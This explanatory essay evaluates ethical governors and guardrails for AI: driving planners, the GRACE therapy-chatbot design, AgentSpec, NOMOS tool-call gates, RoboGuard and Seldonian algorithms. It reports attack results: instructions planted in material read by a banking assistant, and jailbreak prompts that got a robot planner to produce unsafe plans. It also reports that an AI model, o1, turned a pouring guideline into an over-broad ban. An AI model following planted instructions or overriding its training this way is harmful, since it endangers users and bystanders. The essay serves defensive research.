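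Most risks were close to zero, so the team looked at the 100 highest for each group. The ethical planner exposed its own car to about as much risk as the selfish planner, or slightly more. The risks to others were significantly lower, especially for pedestrians and cyclists, whose risk fell by more than the car's rose. They still faced higher risks than people in cars, because a collision does them more harm.

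This is the trade-off the team wanted, but the measure is biased towards their planner. The risks are the planner's own estimates, and it searches for paths where those estimates are low for everyone. The accidents in the simulation are a better test, and in those the total harm to other road users was similar under the ethical and selfish planners. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to unavoidable inaccuracies in the risk model and to the small number of accidents. The simulations therefore show that the planner can shift predicted risk from cyclists to passengers, but are much weaker evidence that fewer cyclists would be hurt.

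The team leaves it to social consensus to set the weights and the maximum acceptable risk, and suggests that countries, cultures or even individuals might choose differently. Letting individuals choose seems a poor idea, because these settings determine how much danger other people face and passengers have an incentive to favour their own safety.

*Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics (2026)* continues this line of work with a motion planner based on collective risk. Neither approach to ethics has yet been tested in real traffic. Driverless taxis carry passengers in several cities, but their crash records reflect the whole system, so researchers can't use them to isolate the effect of a particular rule about risk. Companies are also reluctant to share detailed crash data. In December 2025, Robohub reported that researchers had drawn up a roadmap to encourage them to do so.

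### What carried over

Judged by the four features, the uses differ a good deal:

| Feature | Drone strike | Parkinson's mediator | Road vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written rules | Treaties and mission orders | Clinical guidance, partly for other patients | Traffic law, but little on dividing risk |
| Measurable facts | Location, but not military advantage | Volume and an empty seat, but not dignity | Speed and distance, but not intentions |
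| Safe default | Usually to hold fire | Usually to stay silent | None that always works |
| Time to ask a person | Sometimes, if the link works | Usually | Almost never |

Arkin was right that the checking loop generalises. The mediator kept his blackboard, his two stages and nearly all of his record format, and RSS also compares measured facts with a coded limit and overrides the driving software when necessary. But each project needed new rules, new ways of estimating the facts and a new default action, and most of the work and nearly all of the faults were in these parts. The Munich planner keeps only part of the loop, because most of its ethics is in the cost function that chooses the path.

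Written rules helped less than one might expect. Published guidance supported every rule the mediator used, but viewers still rejected most of what it did, because a robot lacks a therapist's standing to speak even when it follows the same guidance. Narrow rules about physical safety transferred best. Viewers accepted the mediator's safety rule, and the RSS distance rule is simple enough to check by hand. These results fit Arkin's advice to keep military governors to narrow missions better than his hopes for marriage counselling.

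## Whether the design transfers to language models and decisions about people

Arkin's drone has a few weapons and a limited number of places to release them, and the language models in Drinkall's war game chose from a list of 30 actions. But an ordinary assistant built on a language model can write any sentence and, if it has access to a computer, run almost any command. Nobody can list all of these in advance, so a rule has to cover a type of action, such as disclosing private data, and the governor has to decide whether each sentence or command belongs to that type.

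Classifying the proposed action was trivial for the drone, because a proposal to fire is easy to recognize. For a language model, the classification is a prediction. A chatbot can reveal where a patient lives without writing the address, and two programs that look alike can do very different things. Jahn and colleagues, who designed the GRACE governor, borrow an illustration from the philosopher Donald Davidson, in which the same movement is moving a finger, pulling a trigger and committing murder. Moral rules apply to descriptions like "committing murder", but software usually has to start from descriptions like "moving a finger". A governor for a language model can therefore miss a violation by misclassifying the action, even when all its facts about the world are correct.

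Decisions about people raise a different problem, because a governor that checks one prediction at a time can miss unfairness. If software that predicts applicants' grades sets them slightly too low for women, each prediction may look reasonable, and the unfairness appears only across thousands of them.

### How GRACE reasons

In Jahn and colleagues' GRACE, the Moral Module works out which types of action are permissible. The Decision-Making Module, which contains the original agent, picks one of these types and proposes a specific step, such as dialling a number. The Guard then checks that step. A Moral Advisor outside the system, who could be a user or a committee of experts, observes what the agent does and corrects its reasons.

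The Moral Module uses a logic of *default reasons* developed by the philosopher John Horty. A default has the form

P(X) → φ(X)

which means that a fact P about X counts in favour of an action of type φ. Unlike one of Arkin's prohibitions, a default can lose to a stronger one in a particular case and still apply in others. A priority order determines which default wins. If the order does not rank two conflicting defaults, both types of action stay permissible.

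The therapy chatbot in the paper's example starts with two defaults:

- **δ₁:** If X is private data, protect X.
- **δ₂:** If the patient has expressed a wish X, follow it.

The second outranks the first. A patient with depression then writes that they are going to the park and will hurt themselves. The park is the patient's location, which counts as private, so δ₁ applies. δ₂ does not apply because the patient has not asked for anything. The only permissible type of action is therefore to protect the location. An effective report would have to disclose it, so the Decision-Making Module does nothing. The Guard confirms that this does not disclose any information and allows it.

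Every module has worked as designed, and the patient is in danger. The Moral Advisor objects, and the objection has three parts: what the agent did (nothing), what type of action it should have taken (reporting the risk) and why (the harm was foreseeable). The Moral Module first checks whether reporting was on its list of permissible types. If it had been, the fault would lie with the other two modules. It was not, so the Moral Module adds a third default:

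- **δ₃:** If a risk of harm X is foreseeable, report X.

It ranks δ₃ above δ₁, the only default that applied in this case. The table shows what the chatbot may do before and after the correction:

| Situation | Defaults that apply | Permissible types of action |
|---|---|---|
| First message, before the correction | δ₁ | Protect the location |
| Same message, after the correction | δ₁, δ₃ | Report the risk |
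| Patient also asks the chatbot not to intervene | δ₁, δ₂, δ₃ | Report the risk, or follow the wish |

This is a good way to repair a rule. The correction covers every foreseeable risk of harm, not just this patient's, and anyone can read and disagree with it. The designers can also see from it which part of the system was at fault.

### What the therapy example leaves open

The last row of the table is less reassuring. The Moral Module ranked δ₃ above δ₁ but never compared it with δ₂, because the first patient had not expressed a wish. δ₂ and δ₃ are therefore both permissible, and the Decision-Making Module has to choose between them. Jahn and colleagues suggest that this module could consider how real the risk is, how likely an intervention is to succeed, or which option better serves its own goal. But whether to override a suicidal patient's wishes is clearly a moral question, and the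 design was meant to keep such questions out of the part that pursues goals. The advisor could add the missing ranking, but would first have to notice that it was missing.

The same row has a smaller fault. Because δ₃ defeats δ₁, the chatbot no longer has to protect the patient's location, even if it decides not to report. The Guard accepts any step that fits one of the permissible types, so it would accept leaving the patient alone while giving their location to somebody with no reason to have it. This fault would be easy to fix in this example, but much harder to spot among several hundred defaults.

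A system that learns from corrections also has to mishandle someone's case before it can be corrected. Designers could catch some of these errors before release by running the system through many invented conversations to look for gaps in coverage. Jahn and colleagues accept that the reasons the system learns will only be as good as the advisor's feedback.

The example also takes the hardest prediction for granted. Before δ₃ can apply, software has to decide from a few lines of text that harm is foreseeable. A patient who writes "this job is killing me" is probably just tired, while one who mentions giving away their dog may be at serious risk. No ranking of reasons would prevent a false alarm, which could send the police to the home of somebody who had trusted the chatbot.

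In their January 2026 paper, Jahn and colleagues demonstrate the design on these worked cases and leave its evaluation to later work. They plan to measure how much the governor reduces the agent's performance, how reliably the agent keeps to its norms, and whether the system can use advice from real overseers. They mention two proof-of-concept implementations, one for reinforcement learning and one for language models. Lisa Dargasz, a member of the group, described a forerunner in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025). No results from the planned evaluation seem to have appeared, so there are still no error rates for GRACE.

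### Rules for agents that run code

Simpler governors for language models do have error rates. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) describes a small language for writing rules, each with a trigger, a check and an enforcement. One rule triggers when an assistant tries to transfer money, checks whether the recipient is someone other than a verified family member and, if so, makes the assistant ask the user to confirm. Other rules can stop the agent, substitute a fixed action or make the language model reconsider.

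The AgentSpec paper reports a test on an agent that writes and runs code, using 750 risky requests in 25 categories. The agent refused many of these by itself and tried to run code 422 times. AgentSpec's rules flagged 333 of these attempts, or 79%. The paper's headline figure of over 90% seems to leave out two categories in which the code did not contain the requested fault. Without those categories, the rules flagged 333 of 364 attempts, or 91%.

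People then inspected the flagged programs and judged 58 of them harmless, so about one flag in six was a false alarm. In the category for unpacking stored data by a potentially dangerous method, all 24 flagged programs were harmless. The rule had matched the method correctly, but the data was safe. Every request in this test was risky, so the results can't be used to estimate how often the rules would interrupt ordinary programming.

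The results for a simulated household robot look better. Without AgentSpec, the robot carried out 79% of the dangerous instructions in the worst category, breaking and dropping things. With it, the robot carried out none in any of the ten categories, and its success on safe tasks fell only from 58.6% to 54.3%. One rule, which let the robot pour liquids only onto things on an approved list, such as houseplants, covered 96 of the 250 dangerous cases. But people wrote the rules from descriptions of the risks, so high coverage was to be expected. The robot's plan also named each object, so the system didn't have to tell a laptop from a houseplant in camera images.

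Rules written by OpenAI's o1 model were less reliable. They stopped 87% of the risky code in cases o1 had not seen. Some rules protected only the files in its examples and missed similar ones. For the household robot, o1 turned a guideline about pouring liquids safely into a ban on pouring, which would prevent the robot from watering the houseplants. o1 is now an old model, and a current one would probably make fewer of these mistakes.

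### From a company's policy to a gate

Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, start from the policy that many companies already have for their customer service staff. A language model translates the policy into rules about the agent's *tool calls*, which are requests to other software to do things like change a booking or send money. Ordinary software then checks the rules for defects before anyone uses them.

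The checks were necessary. The model translated "authenticate the user before any action" into a rule that blocked every tool until the user had been authenticated, including the two tools that do the authenticating, so no customer could have got past it. Such structural defects affected 37% of the candidate rules for an airline and 13% of those for a shop. In the end, 10 of the 79 airline rules and 5 of the 53 shop rules remained.

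The team also replayed the rules over records of an agent that had worked without them. If a rule would have blocked calls in successful conversations, it was probably wrong. During development, this test exposed a rule that would have blocked 96% of one tool's calls in such conversations. The test takes little effort and measures false alarms before a governor can do damage. Designers of other governors could use it wherever they have records of normal operation.

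Once the rules are in place, the gate decides without a language model. It relies on what customers have written and what the tools have returned, and ignores the agent's own claims about either. The table counts calls that changed something, such as a booking:

| Setting | Calls without the gate | Violations | Calls with the gate | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 353 | 234 (66.3%) | 116 | 3 (2.6%) |
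| Shop | 611 | 188 (30.8%) | 582 | 40 (6.9%) |

After subtracting violations, the number of calls that complied with the policy fell only from 119 to 113 for the airline and rose from 423 to 542 for the shop, perhaps because the agent went back and did blocked steps properly. The gate also made the airline agent complete its tasks more consistently. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) explains that a forbidden change can corrupt a customer's record in a way the agent cannot undo, so blocking the change means the agent can still complete the task.

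The size of the improvement depends on how one reads the airline's policy, which requires the customer's confirmation before a change. If one confirmation can cover a batch of changes, the agent's original violation rate was 36.8%, compared with 66.3% on the stricter reading. The students who coded a speed limit faced a similar ambiguity. The counts also include only violations of clauses that the researchers had encoded in a reference set, so they provide little evidence of how well the rest of the policy was covered.

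In a second test, attackers planted instructions in material that a banking assistant would read. The attacks succeeded 46.5% of the time without the gate and in none of 288 attempts with it. The assistant's success rate on ordinary tasks fell from 79.2% to 70.8% with the gate, though with only 16 tasks the drop could be due to chance.

One of those ordinary tasks was to pay a bill. The rule allowed payments only to accounts that the user had named or dealt with before, and this account number appeared only in the bill. The gate could not tell a genuine bill from a forged one, so it refused the payment. In 8 of the 288 attacks, the assistant misdirected a payment in a way that the bank's policy allowed. *ToolGuardian* (2026) makes the general point that "determinism is not the same as correctness". The gate applied its rules correctly in both situations, so better detection of the facts they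 depend on would not have helped.

These gates are practical because tool calls partly limit what an agent can do. The agent has a fixed set of tools, and each call has named parts that software can compare with a rule. The gate does not control what the agent writes to the customer, which Yu and colleagues leave out of its scope. That limit matters for a therapy chatbot, because its most harmful action may well be something it writes to a user.

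### How well gates do elsewhere

Results from other studies are more mixed. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) tested gates on the same customer service benchmark and found no significant effect. It also notes that each of the best-known enforcement systems was introduced with its own benchmark, which makes their results hard to compare and probably makes them look better than they should.

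*Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites an experiment in which general-purpose monitoring rules flagged 70% of successful attacks on AI agents, but also 29% of harmless runs. If 50 of 1,000 runs were attacks, such rules would catch about 35 of them and interrupt about 280 harmless runs, so nearly nine in ten alarms would be false.

The difference may be partly due to the information available to the rules. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that a formal monitor's value depends as much on what is recorded about an agent's actions as on how expressive the rules are. A rule about the source of an account number is useless if nobody recorded the source. NOMOS had specific rules and kept track of such sources, which is a plausible reason it did so much better.

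### RoboGuard

Fixed rules are hard to write when the right constraint depends on the surroundings. RoboGuard, the guardrail described in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025), therefore starts with only three general rules: respect privacy, do not physically harm anyone, and avoid hazardous areas. A language model uses these rules and a map of the robot's surroundings to write specific constraints in temporal logic, the kind of formal language that shields use. This model never receives the user's instructions, which makes it harder to manipulate. A logic program then checks the robot's plan against the constraints and replaces the plan if it breaks any of them.

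In one demonstration, the researchers told a robot to find a person and collide with them. The map contained no people at first, so RoboGuard wrote no constraint and let the robot explore. When the robot found someone, RoboGuard wrote a constraint that kept the robot away from them.

The main test covered seven harmful behaviours, including blocking an emergency exit and knocking a shelf onto a bystander. The team wrote ten versions of each and tried them in three simulated environments, which makes 210 trials for each method of attack. The planner, built on GPT-4o, nearly always refused direct requests. These are the shares of trials that produced an unsafe plan:

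| Method | Without RoboGuard | With RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Prompt designed to overcome the planner's training | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| Same approach, with full knowledge of RoboGuard's internal state | Not tested | 5.2% |

The robot still completed all ten of its safe tasks, but these were simple jobs such as finding an object, so they are weak evidence about false alarms in more delicate situations. On a real wheeled robot, RoboGuard stopped all the attacks that had worked every time without it.

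Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the logic program always returns a plan that satisfies the constraints. Every failure in the test therefore came from the language model, which had missed a constraint or written the wrong one. Some cases required it to recognise that a hammer can be a weapon. When the team stopped the model from reasoning step by step, successful attacks in the office environments rose from 4.3% to 12.8%, though the proof still held.

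So the 2.3% is essentially an error rate for interpreting three short rules, given a correct map. DeepMind's robot constitutions depend on the same kind of interpretation, but have no proof for the step that follows it. A better model than GPT-4o would probably lower the error rate. Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge that a badly wrong map would cause failures with any model.

### Testing a model before it judges anyone

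For verdicts on people, the constraint can apply to the whole model before anyone uses it. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, a 2019 article in Science, call learning methods that do this *Seldonian algorithms*, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. Such an algorithm must satisfy

Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

Here D is the data, a is the algorithm and a(D) is the model it returns. The function g measures some undesirable behaviour, and a value above zero means the model breaks the constraint. The user chooses g and δ, where δ is the highest acceptable probability that the algorithm returns a model that breaks the constraint.

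The usual procedure has three steps:

1. Split the data into two parts.
2. Use the first part to find a promising model.
3. Use the second part to calculate an upper bound on g that holds with confidence 1 − δ. If the bound is zero or less, return the model. Otherwise, return "No Solution Found".

Suppose a benefits office wants software that wrongly refuses at most 5% of eligible people, with δ = 0.05. A candidate model wrongly refuses 3% of the eligible people in the held-out data. One standard bound, Hoeffding's inequality, adds a margin for bad luck that depends on the number of people, n:

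upper bound = 3% + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

With 1,000 people, the margin is 3.9 percentage points and the bound is 6.9%, so the office gets no model. With 10,000 people, the bound is 4.2% and the model passes. The observed error rate is the same in both cases, but the larger sample gives stronger evidence for it. Hoeffding's inequality gives a conservative bound. Student's t-test, which Thomas and colleagues also use, needs less data, but its guarantee is only approximate.

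An earlier version of the work, *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017), reports an experiment with the records of 43,303 students. The algorithms used nine entrance exam scores to predict each student's average grade over the first three semesters of university. Three standard methods predicted grades that were too high for men and too low for women. The researchers then required the average errors for men and women to be within 0.05 grade points of each other, with a probability of about 95%. Their Seldonian algorithms met this requirement without the user needing to know in advance why the standard methods had gone wrong.

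They also applied the idea to insulin doses for a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. The constraint was that a new dosing policy must not make dangerously low blood sugar more common than the current policy did. Across 200 trials, a standard algorithm often proposed policies that broke this constraint, even though its objective penalised low blood sugar. The Seldonian algorithm never proposed one, and it could find an improvement with three to six months of data. Until then, it left the patient's existing policy in place.

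*Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) extends the Seldonian method to the long-term effects of decisions, since a loan that looks fair today may leave the borrower worse off in two years. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) applies it to the training of language models. But *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) notes that a Seldonian algorithm can't regulate a model that somebody else has already trained. A public agency that buys its software could still run the held-out test on the finished product, but it would have no way to correct a product that failed.

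### Groups and individuals

The guarantee covers averages. Suppose the software predicts one woman's grade half a point too high and another's half a point too low. Their average error is zero, which satisfies the constraint, but the second woman may still lose her place at university. Neither she nor the university could use the guarantee to show whether the software had misjudged her. For the diabetic patient, the average is over days, so a policy can meet the constraint and still endanger the patient one night.

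Setting δ at 5% means that the procedure has at most a 5% chance of returning a model that breaks the constraint, not that the model treats 5% of people unfairly. If a model does break the constraint, the unfairness affects everyone it judges. If 1,000 employers each ran the procedure once, up to 50 on average could end up with such a model without knowing it.

Small groups get the weakest protection, or none. If the benefits office wanted the 5% limit to hold separately for a minority with only 200 people in the held-out data, the Hoeffding margin alone would be 8.7 percentage points, so even a model that made no mistakes would fail. A tighter bound would help, but less data always means a wider margin. The result would be "No Solution Found", which is a safe default only if the office's existing procedure is acceptable. That procedure may be worse than the rejected model, and the office's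 other options would be to collect more data or drop the constraint for that group.

Coverage is a problem here too. Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that their framework does not address undesirable behaviour that the user never considered. A model that passes a test of fairness between men and women may still be unfair to older applicants. The test also does not protect people if the next year's applicants differ from those in the data.

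Seldonian algorithms are therefore better seen as a complement to a governor than as a type of governor. They can detect a pattern that no check on single decisions would reveal, but they don't intervene in individual decisions once the model is running.

### Acne prescriptions in Utah

A pilot in Utah has most of the parts of an ethical governor, though nobody describes it as one. It combines limits on single decisions with human review. In October 2026, the state began letting an AI system from Nolla Health prescribe acne treatments to new patients. According to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, the system evaluates symptoms and recommends medication without an in-person visit to a doctor.

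The system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of review. For the first 100 patients, a doctor approves every prescription before it takes effect. Doctors then review the decisions afterwards until the 500th patient, and after that they check a sample each week.

The list works like a coded constraint and prevents the software from prescribing an opioid, whatever the software concludes. But it does not help the software predict whether a patient has acne or which treatment would suit them. If the software mistakes another skin condition for acne, it will choose a permitted cream for the wrong disease. Only a doctor's review can catch that mistake, and after the first 100 patients, the review comes too late to stop the prescription.

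The stages also limit how much anyone can learn. If doctors found no errors in the first 100 cases, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. After 500 cases without an error, it could still be as high as 0.6%. That rate seems acceptable for a mild skin treatment, especially as a patient whose acne does not improve can see a doctor. But 500 cases would be too few to rule out rare but serious mistakes, and a small weekly sample would take a long time to find them.

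The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) limits the company as well as the software. It runs for twelve months and relaxes the rules only for the services in the approved proposal. The company may not use its terms of service to escape liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the system's outputs. This keeps it from passing the cost of that harm to patients through those terms, but does not settle who is to blame for an honest statistical error. The state also says the agreement is not an endorsement.

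The pilot is too new to have published results. Its design depends heavily on the choice of acne, where a wrong prescription usually does little harm and a patient can nearly always wait for a doctor. Insulin would also fit on a short approved list, but a single wrong dose can kill a patient before an end-of-week review finds the mistake.
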